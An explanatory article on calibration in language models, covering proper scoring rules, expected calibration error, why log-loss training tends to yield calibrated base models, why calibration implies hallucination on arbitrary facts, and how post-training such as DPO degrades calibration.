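# Calibration in language models: how log-loss training, errors on arbitrary facts and post-training are related

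## Calibration, log-loss and facts that follow no pattern

A language model is a computer program that takes the start of a text and computes a probability for each word, or fragment of a word, that could come next. It writes by repeatedly drawing from those probabilities. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. Researchers can check a model's probabilities the way meteorologists check rain forecasts. The probabilities are calibrated if about 70% of the things given a probability of 70% happen, and the same holds at other levels, such as 20% and 95%. A calibrated model can still often make false statements. The usual training method tends to produce calibrated probabilities, but Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, argue that a certain kind of calibration leads to false statements, at least about facts that no rule can predict, such as a stranger's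 birthday.

### A model as a probability distribution

The units that a model works with are tokens: common words, pieces of rarer ones, punctuation marks. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the example of "DEEPSEEK", which can enter a model as the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. The probability of a whole text is the product of its next-token probabilities:

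P(t₁ t₂ … tₘ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₘ | t₁ … tₘ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 after the words "The capital of France is", and then gives the full stop a probability of 0.8, the continuation "Paris." has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

Because of this identity, a program that predicts the next token can also generate documents, and vice versa. But a program can predict well and still generate false statements. Kalai and Vempala illustrate this with a sentence about Alexa Wilkins eating a tuna sandwich last Tuesday because the reviews were good. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is making a good prediction. A program that generates such sentences from scratch will produce many that are plausible but false, because almost all combinations of person, lunch and day never happened.

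Developers train language models in two stages. Pretraining fits the model to a very large body of text and produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference tuning on judgements about which of two answers is better, or reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of outputs that earn a high score. Post-training often harms calibration, so a calibration figure means little unless readers know whether it describes the base model or the post-trained one.

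### Log-loss and proper scoring rules

Pretraining lowers log-loss, also called cross-entropy. This is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that occurred, averaged over the training text. With natural logarithms, a token given a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one given 0.01 has a loss of 4.61. The loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, the log-loss of a document is the total over its tokens.

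Statisticians knew log-loss as a way to score human forecasters long before language models existed. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau worried that under many scoring schemes a forecaster could gain by announcing something other than what he expected. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score that removes this incentive. Such a score is called a proper scoring rule. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if no other report has a better expected score than the forecaster's actual probabilities, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. Gneiting and Raftery write scores as rewards to maximise, whereas machine-learning papers usually write losses to minimise, so log-loss is Gneiting and Raftery's logarithmic score with the sign reversed.

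A yes/no event is enough to see why log-loss qualifies. Let the event have a true probability q, and let the forecaster announce f. The loss is −log f if the event happens and −log(1 − f) if it does not, so the expected loss is

L(f) = −q log f − (1 − q) log(1 − f)

The slope of this curve is −q/f + (1 − q)/(1 − f), which simplifies to (f − q) / (f(1 − f)). The denominator is positive for any f between 0 and 1, so the loss falls while f is below q, rises once f is above q, and has its only minimum at f = q.

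Squared error, (f − outcome)² with the outcome written as 1 or 0, is strictly proper too. Its expected value works out at q(1 − q) + (f − q)², which is again lowest at f = q. Absolute error, the plain distance between forecast and outcome, looks just as reasonable but fails, as one of the exercises in the teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) brings out. For an event with a true probability of 70%, the expected losses are:

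| Forecast f | Log-loss | Squared error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | infinite | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Under absolute error, the forecaster does best by claiming certainty. Simple right-or-wrong marking, which Gneiting and Raftery call the zero-one score, is proper but not strictly proper. It counts only the top-ranked answer, so a forecaster who gives that answer 51% gets the same mark as one who gives it 99%.

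Forecasting sites use both strictly proper scores: Good Judgment Open scores its participants with the Brier score and Metaculus with the logarithmic score, according to the review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025). Log-loss is convenient for text because it depends only on the probability of what occurred. The Brier score also needs the probabilities of all the alternatives, and nobody can list every document that could have appeared in place of the one in the training data.

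### Measuring calibration

Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, used the example of a weather forecaster. The forecaster is well calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on 30% of the days for which they announced a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. A calibration curve plots observed frequency against announced probability, and for a well-calibrated forecaster it is the diagonal.

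The definition of calibration compares a batch of forecasts with a batch of outcomes, so nobody has to decide what the "true" probability of rain was on a particular Tuesday. Dawid considers this an advantage. The same applies to language models. We can ask how often answers given with 70% confidence turn out right, even though it would be odd to speak of the true probability that a given person was born on 3 July.

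Calibration is a weak requirement, though. Dawid points out that a forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every day will meet it. In an example from Brier's paper, it rained on three out of ten occasions. A constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42 on his scale, where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible score. The forecaster's actual forecasts, which varied with the weather, scored 0.19. The constant forecast lacks what Gneiting and Raftery call sharpness, which is how far forecasts concentrate on particular outcomes.

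Papers on language models mostly boil the calibration curve down to one number, the expected calibration error (ECE). The experimenter sorts N answers into M groups, or bins, of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the bins:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of answers in bin m, acc(Bₘ) is the share that are right, and conf(Bₘ) is their average confidence. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and another 100 at 50% confidence, of which 50 are right. The gaps between accuracy and confidence are 0.20 and 0, and each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.10.

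The Brier score, in the form usual for single answers, is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome:

BS = (1/N) Σᵢ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

where fᵢ is the confidence in answer i and oᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. (Brier himself summed over all the possible outcomes, hence his maximum of 2.) For the same 200 answers it comes to 0.25. Now correct the overconfident half from 90% to 70%: the ECE drops to 0 and the Brier score to 0.23. Alternatively, put the model's overall accuracy of 60% on every answer. The ECE is again 0, but the Brier score is 0.24, slightly worse, because the confidence no longer separates the better answers from the poorer ones. ECE is blind to that loss.

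ECE also depends on how the experimenter bins the predictions and which answer options they count. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, use ten bins of equal width and count the model's confidence in all four options of a multiple-choice question. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, put equal numbers of predictions in each of ten bins and, for multiple choice, count only the most likely option. Within a bin, overconfidence on some answers can cancel underconfidence on others. Two models with an ECE of 0.05 in different papers are therefore not necessarily equally well calibrated.

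### Calibrated and almost always wrong

Suppose the training text never mentions a certain woman's birthday, and a model gives each of the 365 dates (leaving out 29 February) a probability of 1/365. The model is calibrated, because over many people like her, the dates that get 1/365 are right about once in 365 times. But if the model has to name a date, it will be wrong about 99.7% of the time.

A model with no information about the date minimises its expected log-loss by spreading its probability evenly over all 365 days. Its expected log-loss is then 5.90, the natural logarithm of 365. Putting 90% on one date and dividing the rest evenly among the others raises it to about 8.18. Similarly, Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that spreads its probability evenly over every possible string of text satisfies their calibration condition without any knowledge of the language.

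A model can also be accurate but poorly calibrated. If it answers every question correctly with 60% confidence, it has perfect accuracy but an ECE of 0.40.

The birthday model's ignorance becomes a falsehood when the model names a date. Giving 3 July a probability of 1/365 commits the model to very little, but the sentence "She was born on 3 July" is a definite claim, and the reader doesn't see the probability behind it.

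### Four readings of a model's confidence

To check calibration on questions and answers, an experimenter first has to get a confidence out of the model. Four methods are common.

- The probability of an option letter. The prompt lists the possible answers as A, B, C and D, and the experimenter reads off the probability of each letter as the next token. Kadavath and colleagues explain why the letters matter. Without them, the probability of one answer is scattered over its paraphrases, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".
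- The share of repeated samples that agree. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, put the same question to a model many times, drawing each response from its unaltered probabilities, and use a second model to reduce every response to a short answer. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" all go into one group. The confidence is the share of responses in the largest group.
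- The probability of "true", written P(True). The prompt shows a question with a proposed answer and asks whether the answer is correct; the experimenter reads off the probability of the token "true". Kadavath and colleagues apply this to answers that the model itself produced earlier.
- A confidence stated in words. The prompt asks for a percentage, or for a phrase from a fixed scale. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues use seven phrases from "very low" to "very high" and convert them to evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1.

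The four readings may not agree. A stated percentage is generated text, and a model can output "90%" for an answthat appears in only 40 of 100 samples. A claim that a model is calibrated is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which reading was used. Option letters are the simplest to interpret, but someone must supply the candidate answers, which chatbot users rarely do.

### Arbitrary facts, hallucination and abstention

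Kalai and Vempala distinguish systematic facts, which follow from rules, from arbitrary facts, which do not. A model can get a systematic fact right without having seen it in training. For example, a model that has learned to compare numbers will correctly judge that 572 is less than 120523 even if that pair never appeared in its training text. Arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday or what Alexa Wilkins had for lunch, cannot be worked out from other information.

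Language models can learn arbitrary facts that appear often enough in their training text. Einstein's birthday follows no rule, but it occurs so often in print that large models seldom get it wrong, as Kalai and colleagues note. Models have difficulty with arbitrary facts that the training text contains rarely or not at all. Some facts are only partly arbitrary. A person's first name, for example, gives some hint of the decade of their birth but none of the day. Kalai and colleagues exclude such cases from their mathematical model by assuming that the correct answer to each question is chosen at random, independently of the others.

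A hallucination is a plausible false statement produced by a language model. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* defines it in nearly the same words. The journal version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds that the falsehoods are confident. Others define a hallucination as output without a basis in the training data or the prompt. For factual claims, this is nearly equivalent to the first definition if all the training data are true. Errors on systematic facts are often given other names, such as reasoning or arithmetic errors.

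Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The correct date is in autumn. Three samples are too few to estimate the model's confidence, but all three dates differed, which is roughly what one would expect if its probability was spread over many dates.

The instruction had allowed the model to abstain, which means giving a response such as "I don't know" that makes no claim. Kalai and colleagues count abstentions as valid outputs rather than errors, so a model that abstained on every question would never hallucinate, but it would be useless. A model can sometimes give a vaguer answer instead, such as "sometime in autumn", which would have been true here.

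## Why training on log-loss leaves little miscalibration

Kalai and colleagues offer an explanation for why base models tend to be calibrated even though no model matches the true probabilities of everything people write. If a model is miscalibrated in a certain way, a single small change, multiplying some of its probabilities by a constant, would lower the log-loss, and training should already have found that improvement. A strictly proper score is best on average at the true probabilities, but that alone does little to explain why models still some way from those probabilities tend to be calibrated.

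### The rescaling argument

Write p for the training distribution, the source of the training texts, and p̂ for the model. Choose a threshold t and let A be the set of all texts to which the model gives a probability above t. Then p̂(A) is the probability that a text generated by the model falls in A, and p(A) is the probability that a training text does. The calibration gap is the difference between them:

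δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|

Suppose p̂(A) = 0.70 and p(A) = 0.60. The model is then overconfident about A as a whole, and δ is 0.10.

Now multiply the probability of every text in A by a positive number s, leave the other texts alone, and divide everything by a constant so that the total is 1 again. The constant is

Z(s) = s × p̂(A) + 1 − p̂(A)

The multiplication lowers the loss on each text in A by log s, and the division raises the loss on every text by log Z(s). Averaged over the training distribution, the log-loss becomes

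L(s) = L(1) − p(A) log s + log Z(s)

and its slope is −p(A)/s + p̂(A)/Z(s). At s = 1, where nothing has changed yet, Z is 1 and the slope is p̂(A) − p(A), which has magnitude δ. So unless δ is zero, nudging s up or down lowers the loss.

The loss is lowest where the slope is zero, at

s* = [p(A) / (1 − p(A))] / [p̂(A) / (1 − p̂(A))]

This is the odds of A under the training distribution divided by its odds under the model. In the example it is 1.5/2.33, or about 0.64, and the corrected model gives A a probability of exactly 0.60. Substituting s* into L(s) gives the saving:

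L(1) − L(s*) = p(A) log [p(A) / p̂(A)] + (1 − p(A)) log [(1 − p(A)) / (1 − p̂(A))]

The right-hand side is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the extra log-loss from using one distribution when another is correct. Here each distribution has only two outcomes, "in A" and "not in A". In the example the saving is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.3), about 0.023 nats (the unit of log-loss with natural logarithms).

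The saving is always at least 2δ², which is a case of Pinsker's inequality. If p(A) is fixed at q and p̂(A) = f varies, the slope of the saving is (f − q) / (f(1 − f)), as it was for the yes/no forecast. Since f(1 − f) is at most 1/4, this slope is at least as steep as 4(f − q), the slope of 2(f − q)². Both curves are zero at f = q, so the saving never falls below 2δ².

Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) had already proved a more general version in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*. They take any numerical feature of a text and multiply the text's probability by the exponential of α times that feature. The best α makes the feature's average under the model equal to its true average. It lowers the log-loss by at least the square of the original gap between the two averages, divided by twice an upper bound on the feature's variance. A feature that is 1 on A and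 0 elsewhere has a variance of at most 1/4, so the reduction is again at least 2δ².

### What limits the gap

Read in the other direction, the inequality limits δ. If rescaling could save no more than ε nats, δ is at most √(ε/2). With p(A) fixed at 0.60, the numbers are:

| p̂(A) | δ | Guaranteed saving, 2δ² (nats) | Actual saving (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.0050 | 0.0054 |
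| 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.0200 | 0.0226 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.0800 | 0.1046 |

This bound does not depend on how high the model's log-loss is. A model's excess loss over a perfect model comes partly from the two-outcome divergence above and partly from errors in how it spreads probability among the texts inside A and among those outside it. Rescaling removes only the divergence. A weak model can therefore misjudge individual texts by hundreds of nats and still have a δ of zero, while a much stronger model can have a δ of 0.10, which adds about 0.02 nats to its loss. The uniform distribution has a δ of zero because A then contains either all texts or none.

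### The general result for yes/no predictions

In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) worked out when this reasoning holds for predictors in general. In their setting, a predictor f gives each input x a probability f(x) that a yes/no outcome y will be 1. A post-processing function replaces f(x) with another number that depends only on f(x). For example, it might turn every 0.7 into 0.6.

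The argument starts from the fact that, under a strictly proper loss, a predictor is perfectly calibrated if and only if no post-processing function lowers its expected loss. This can be proved by looking at all the cases where the prediction is v. If the outcome happens in a fraction v of them, v is the best prediction because the loss is proper. If it happens at some other rate, predicting that rate instead lowers the loss. Calibration therefore requires only that the predictor be locally optimal, meaning that relabelling its own outputs wouldn't lower its loss, and the predictor need not be close to the truth.

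Real networks are never perfectly calibrated, and they cannot easily compute functions that jump about. Błasiok and colleagues therefore consider only smooth corrections, where the amount added to v changes no faster than v itself. They call the largest reduction in expected squared loss from such a correction the post-processing gap (pGap). On the calibration side they use the smooth calibration error (smCE), which is the largest average of (y − f(x)) × η(f(x)) over all functions η that stay between −1 and 1 and change no faster than their input. For every predictor and every data distribution,

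smCE² ≤ pGap ≤ 2 × smCE

A predictor that gives heads a probability of 0.6 for a fair coin has an smCE of 0.1 and a pGap of 0.01, so its pGap equals the lower bound, smCE². For log-loss, the proven bounds are 2 × smCE² ≤ pGap ≤ 4 × smCE. Both quantities are redefined here in terms of the logit, log(v / (1 − v)), which a network computes just before it outputs a probability. The rescaling argument has the same form, because multiplying the odds of A by s adds log s to its logit.

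Minimising a proper loss does not always lead to such a local optimum. The counterexample in the same paper uses logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum of the inputs through an S-shaped curve. Half of the examples have label 0, with x spread evenly between −3 and 1, and the other half have label 1, with x spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of label 1 is 0 when x is below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. Logistic regression could output 0.5 everywhere, which is perfectly calibrated, but a sloping S-curve has a lower log-loss, so training produces the S-curve, which is badly miscalibrated. A post-processing function could flatten the middle of the curve and lower the loss further, but logistic regression cannot represent the result.

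It therefore matters whether correcting a model's predictions gives another model in the same class. It does for decision trees, because a correction only changes the numbers on the leaves. Błasiok and colleagues also prove a result for any class that contains all smooth corrections of its members. Suppose training finds the member that minimizes squared loss plus λ times a measure of complexity, and a correction adds at most 1 to that complexity. Then pGap is at most λ, because a correction that reduced the loss by more than λ would give a model with a lower total. It follows that smCE is at most √λ.

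*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to multicalibration in neural networks, which means calibration within every sizeable group of inputs that some smaller network, of k nodes, can pick out. If a network violates this, adding k + 2 nodes can correct the violation and lower the squared loss. The best achievable loss lies between 0 and 1 and never rises as networks grow, so there are at most (k + 2)/α sizes at which k + 2 more nodes would lower it by more than α. At every other size, a network whose loss is within ε of the best for its size is multicalibrated to within √(α + ε). For k = 100 and α = 0.01, at most 10,200 sizes are exceptions, and a loss-minimising network of any other size is multicalibrated to within 0.1. An appendix extends the result to other proper losses, including log-loss.

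### From the theorems to real training

Neither paper proves that ordinary training produces a calibrated network. The multicalibration theorem assumes a network near the global minimum for its size, with unlimited data and computation, which the paper calls "highly unrealistic". The paper on proper losses covers only yes/no outcomes and gives a heuristic argument for deep networks. A few additional layers could compute a smooth correction, so if that correction reduced the loss much, gradient descent would have found it or the developers would have added the layers. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the equivalence also holds for language models and for the meaning of whole answers. To conclude that the models are calibrated, they too have to assume that pretraining leaves no easily learned improvement unused.

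Training lowers the loss on the training examples, but calibration on new examples depends on the loss on those new examples. An earlier generation of image classifiers fitted small data sets perfectly, so their loss was higher on new examples than on training examples, and they were poorly calibrated. Many large language models go through their training text only once, so each text is new when the model trains on it, and the two losses are nearly equal.

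Removing a δ saves so little loss that training might not correct it. If a document has 1,000 tokens and the model loses 2 nats on each, removing a δ of 0.10 saves 0.023 nats out of 2,000, about one part in 90,000. This is less serious than it looks, partly because the gradient shrinks in proportion to δ, whereas the saving shrinks with its square. A large corpus also allows p(A) to be estimated precisely. With 240,000 documents, the standard error is about 0.001, a tenth of a δ of 0.01. The training data therefore contain the information needed to correct the error, but whether a given training run does so has to be tested.

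### Long texts

Kalai and colleagues limit their claim to models "powerful enough to approximate such simple rescaling". The rescaling is simple for a table of whole texts, but a language model outputs one token at a time. To multiply the probability of every text in A by s, it would have to multiply the probability of each next token w after a beginning u by

[1 + (s − 1) × P(A | u w)] / [1 + (s − 1) × P(A | u)]

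where P(A | u) is the probability, under the model, that a text beginning with u ends up in A. The network therefore needs an estimate of where its text is heading from the first token on. For a birthday this is easy, because the answer is over in a few tokens. For a long story it may be out of reach.

Measurements on long texts support this. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) compared a model's entropy, the average of −log p̂ over texts it generated, with its log-loss, the same average over texts that people wrote. The two are equal in a calibrated model. They tested base models from four families, with up to about 70 billion parameters, which continued Wikipedia passages, stories and solutions to programming problems for up to 1,024 tokens. Entropy per token rose well above the log-loss, and the gap widened as the text got longer.

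Larger models barely did better on the two prose data sets, where the error shrank roughly as model size to the power −0.05, compared with −0.3 for code. Cao and colleagues suspect that rare tokens are the cause, because once a model generates one, it becomes part of the context and disrupts the text that follows.

A correction with a single parameter exists here too. Braverman and colleagues proved that raising the probability of every whole text to the same power and renormalising would make entropy match log-loss without increasing the log-loss. But the renormalising constant is a sum over all possible texts, which no computer can carry out. So a large miscalibration can survive log-loss training when the network has no feasible way to represent the correction.

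This probably affects δ too, because A also depends on p̂ of the whole text. If a model's own long texts typically have lower probabilities than human ones, a threshold between the two puts most human texts in A and most generated texts outside it, which makes δ large. The case for a small δ is much stronger for short factual answers.

### One threshold and one distribution

δ can be zero even when the model's probabilities are wrong, because errors within A can cancel. Suppose A consists of two groups of texts, to which the model gives total probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3 when the true values are 0.3 and 0.4. Both p̂(A) and p(A) are 0.7, so δ is zero. Kalai and colleagues define δ at a single threshold and describe it as weaker than ECE, which covers all confidence levels. Their lower bound on the error rate requires δ at only one threshold. The rescaling argument also works at any other threshold,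 but the model must be able to represent another correction for each one.

A model that is calibrated over the whole training distribution can also be miscalibrated on a particular set of questions. Suppose quiz questions make up 1% of the training text and the model has a δ of 0.10 on them. Correcting this would save at least 0.02 nats per quiz text, but only about 0.0002 nats averaged over all the text. The multicalibration theorem is similarly weak for rare groups. If it guarantees a bound of 0.01 over all inputs, the average gap within a group that makes up 1% of them can still be as large as 0.01/0.01 = 1, the maximum possible. Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge this problem in a footnote. Their argument requires local optimality on each question set separately, which they consider plausible if the set resembles a reasonably large part of the pretraining text.

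### Estimating δ

An auditor can measure δ without knowing which texts are true. In the procedure Kalai and colleagues describe, the auditor samples training texts and model-generated texts, computes the model's probability for each text, and compares the fraction of each sample with probabilities above the threshold. If 6,000 of 10,000 training texts and 7,000 of 10,000 generated texts are above it, the estimate of δ is 0.10, with a standard error of about 0.007.

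When the model answers questions, the auditor draws prompts from a fixed distribution and compares training answers with generated ones, using the probability of each answer given its prompt. If the rescaling renormalises the answer probabilities for each prompt separately, the slope of the log-loss at s = 1 still has magnitude δ. Rescaling can also still reduce the log-loss by at least 2δ², although the exact reduction is no longer a single two-outcome divergence.

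The auditor needs access to the model's probabilities and must sample from them unaltered. Many applications suppress unlikely tokens during generation, which changes the distribution under test. Using texts from the same source that were left out of training is also safer, because a model may give inflated probabilities to texts it has memorised, which would raise the estimate of p(A).

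## From token probabilities to confidence in an answer

Log-loss scores a language model token by token, but a reader wants to know how far to trust an answer, and the same answer can be worded in many ways. Asked for the capital of France, a model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.35, "It's Paris" 0.20 and "The capital of France is Paris" 0.15. Its total probability for Paris is then at least 0.70, twice that of the most likely wording.

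### Calibrated tokens, unreliable answers

Kalai and Vempala illustrate the problem with trigram models, an old type of language model that predicts each word from the two words before it, using counts from its training text. If "of" follows "the capital" 40% of the time in that text, the model gives "of" a probability of 0.40 there, and "of" will follow about 40% of the time in new text from the same source. The model is therefore calibrated on tokens almost by construction. But it writes mostly gibberish, because two words of context are too few to keep a sentence on its subject. Hallucination was not a major problem with trigram models because gibberish is rarely plausible.

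A fluent model's probabilities can also be calibrated for tokens but badly calibrated for whole answers. Suppose every answer is ten tokens long, and the model always gives its preferred next token a probability of 0.8. On the easy half of the questions, the preferred token is always correct. On the hard half, it is correct 60% of the time. The preferred token is therefore correct 80% of the time overall, matching its probability, because the errors on easy and hard questions cancel in the average. They don't cancel when the token probabilities are multiplied to give the probability of an answer. The model gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.8¹⁰, about 0.11, but that answer is correct about 50% of the time, since it is always correct on the easy questions and almost never on the hard ones.

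Option letters avoid both difficulties, because a single token is the whole answer.

### Grouping responses by meaning

For open questions, Nakkiran and colleagues, a team at Apple, add up the probabilities of all the responses that have the same meaning. They call the rule that sorts responses into groups a collapsing function, B. If P(z | x) is the probability of response z to question x, the probability of group k is

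π(k | x) = Σ P(z | x), summed over all responses z with B(x, z) = k

The model's semantic confidence is the probability of the largest group, which the experimenter estimates from samples. If 31 of 50 responses mean Paris, the estimated confidence is 0.62. The model is semantically calibrated if, over many questions with a confidence of about 0.62, the largest group matches the reference answer about 62% of the time, and likewise at every other confidence level.

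This definition scores only the most common answer, but a user who receives one response at random will sometimes get a different one. If a calibrated model's confidence is 0.62, the most common answer is right 62% of the time. A single response gives that answer and is right in 0.62 × 0.62, or 38%, of cases. Less common answers can add at most 0.38 × 0.38 to this, so between 38% and 53% of single responses are right.

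A stricter definition would also require the shares of all the smaller groups to be calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues think this is too much to expect, because when there are many possible answers, the shares can be wrong in more ways than a model could learn to correct from a realistic amount of data.

Mathematically, a collapsing function can group responses by any rule, even a useless one such as the number of letters. A model can be calibrated under one grouping and not under another, and the theory is meant to predict which groupings a model will be calibrated under.

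### Calibration as the absence of a useful reweighting

The main theorem carries the rescaling argument over from sets of high-probability texts to groups of answers. Let τ be a function that assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each level of confidence c. The reweighted model multiplies the probability of every response in the largest group by the exponential of τ(c) and renormalises, which changes the confidence to

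c′ = c e^τ / (c e^τ + 1 − c)

With c = 0.70 and τ = −0.44, c′ is 0.60. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, on a given distribution of questions, a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no choice of τ lowers its log-loss.

The proof is similar to the earlier one. Over questions with confidence c, a small τ changes the average loss by about τ times the difference between confidence and accuracy, so some τ lowers the loss unless confidence and accuracy are equal. If they are equal at every level of confidence, even a large τ does not lower the loss, because the loss is convex in τ.

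An appendix extends the result to models that are only roughly calibrated. If the average gap between confidence and accuracy is e, the best reweighting lowers the loss by at least 2e² and at most 4e nats per question, provided τ can take somewhat larger values. These are the same bounds as for yes/no predictions. For a gap of 0.05, the reduction is between 0.005 and 0.2 nats per question.

The theorem holds for any model and any grouping, so we cannot use it alone to determine whether a particular model is calibrated. To conclude that a model is calibrated, we also need a reason to think that training has already made the useful reweightings.

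### Predicting the answer before writing it

As with whole texts, a language model has to carry out the reweighting one token at a time. Suppose half of a model's responses to a question open with "Paris", and all of these give Paris as the answer. The other half open with "The", and 40% of them go on to name Paris. The model's confidence in Paris is 0.50 + 0.20 = 0.70. To lower it to 0.60, the model has to reduce how often it opens with "Paris" from 50% to 43%, and how often it names Paris after "The" from 40% to 30%.

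To shift the first token's probabilities by the right amount, the network has to estimate two things before it writes anything, its confidence on the question and the chance that each possible opening leads to the largest group. Its confidence determines whether a correction is needed and how large it should be. The network doesn't need information about which answer is correct.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit on top of the model could do the reweighting. The circuit applies the same token-by-token correction as for whole texts, with e^τ as the factor s and the largest group as the set A. The network can represent this reweighting easily if it can easily compute the chance that a response will end up in the largest group.

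The equivalence with reweighting is the only link between ordinary pretraining and semantic calibration that has a complete proof, and the rest of the argument is conjecture. Training may not find a correction even if a small circuit can represent it. Błasiok and colleagues' theorem on multicalibration supports the assumption that it will, but only by analogy.

Nakkiran and colleagues reduce the argument to a testable rule of thumb. A base model should be semantically calibrated on a set of questions if it can easily learn to predict, from the question alone, how its own answers will be distributed. Checking this condition requires only the questions and the model, not reference answers.

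The rule leads to three predictions. Base models should be calibrated when they answer directly, whether in a word or a sentence. Post-training that does not minimise log-loss or another proper loss, such as reinforcement learning or preference tuning, can destroy this calibration, though the theory does not require it to. Calibration can also fail when a model reasons step by step, because the model cannot predict the final answer before it has done the reasoning.

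### Tests on base models

The experiments cover more than 650 combinations of model, question set and style of response. The models have 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and come from the Qwen, Mistral, Llama and Gemma families. (The main text has "Gemini" instead of "Gemma", but the list of models has Gemma, Google's open-weight series.) Among the question sets, GSM8K contains grade-school math word problems, and OpenMathInstruct-2 contains mostly competition math problems. TriviaQA contains trivia questions, and SimpleQA contains factual questions that its makers chose to be hard for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

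Each prompt contained five example questions with answers in the desired style: a word or phrase, a complete sentence, or, for mathematics only, step-by-step reasoning followed by an answer. The full-sentence examples varied in structure so that the model would spread one answer over many wordings. The experimenters drew 50 responses to each question at temperature 1. Temperature sharpens or flattens the token probabilities before sampling, and a value of 1 leaves them unchanged.

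Nakkiran and colleagues used simple text-matching rules to extract the final answer from most of the mathematical responses. For the sentences and the factual questions, they used Qwen3-14B-Instruct, a post-trained model, to reduce each response to its core answer. They also used it to check whether two answers to a factual question, such as "Seattle, WA" and "Seattle", meant the same. They measured error with SmoothECE, a version of ECE that replaces the bins with a moving average, and set the width of that average to 0.05 to keep the results comparable with ordinary ECE.

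Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, and calibration was about as good for full-sentence answers as for single words. The second finding is more informative because the same answer can be worded as many different sentences, which divides its probability among them. If calibration depended on wording, it should have been worse for sentences.

The appendix gives figures for individual models. These are the errors of three models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family on the competition problems:

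| Model size (parameters) | Base, short answer | Base, sentence | Base, reasoning | Post-trained, short answer | Post-trained, sentence | Post-trained, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.230 | 0.941 | 0.490 | 0.099 |
| 8 billion | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.203 | 0.947 | 0.507 | 0.126 |
| 14 billion | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.202 | 0.951 | 0.504 | 0.154 |

When the three base models answer directly, their calibration errors are at most about 0.03, and the largest model is no better calibrated than the smallest. Nakkiran and colleagues also compared a wider set of models, using accuracy as a stand-in for scale because developers rarely publish enough about training to compare models by computation or data. They found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error for base models that answer directly, and even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well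 calibrated.

Earlier work on multiple-choice questions, including that of Kadavath and colleagues, found that larger base models were better calibrated. The two results use different measures of confidence, so they don't contradict each other. The lack of a size effect also fits the theory, because a small model gets more questions wrong but can still predict that its answers to a hard question will vary widely.

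### Models after post-training

The post-trained models were often miscalibrated, and most of the miscalibrated ones were overconfident. The gap of about 0.94 for short answers means that a model gives nearly the same answer every time and is nearly always wrong. Competition problems are hard to solve without intermediate steps, but the answer format or the way answers were extracted may also have contributed to the gap.

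An overconfident model's calibration error also depends on how hard the questions are. A model that gives the same answer every time has a confidence of 1, so its calibration error is about 1 minus its accuracy, or 0.70 if it gets 30% of the questions right and 0.10 if it gets 90% right. Overconfident models can therefore look better calibrated just because they make fewer mistakes. Apart from this limit, Nakkiran and colleagues found little relation between accuracy and calibration error.

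Base and post-trained models in these comparisons usually differ by several stages of training, so one cannot tell which stage made calibration worse. One comparison separates the stages by using three related models: Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model with 7 billion parameters; the same model after supervised fine-tuning; and the fine-tuned model after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the model to favour the preferred response in pairs of responses. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and fine-tuned models were better calibrated.

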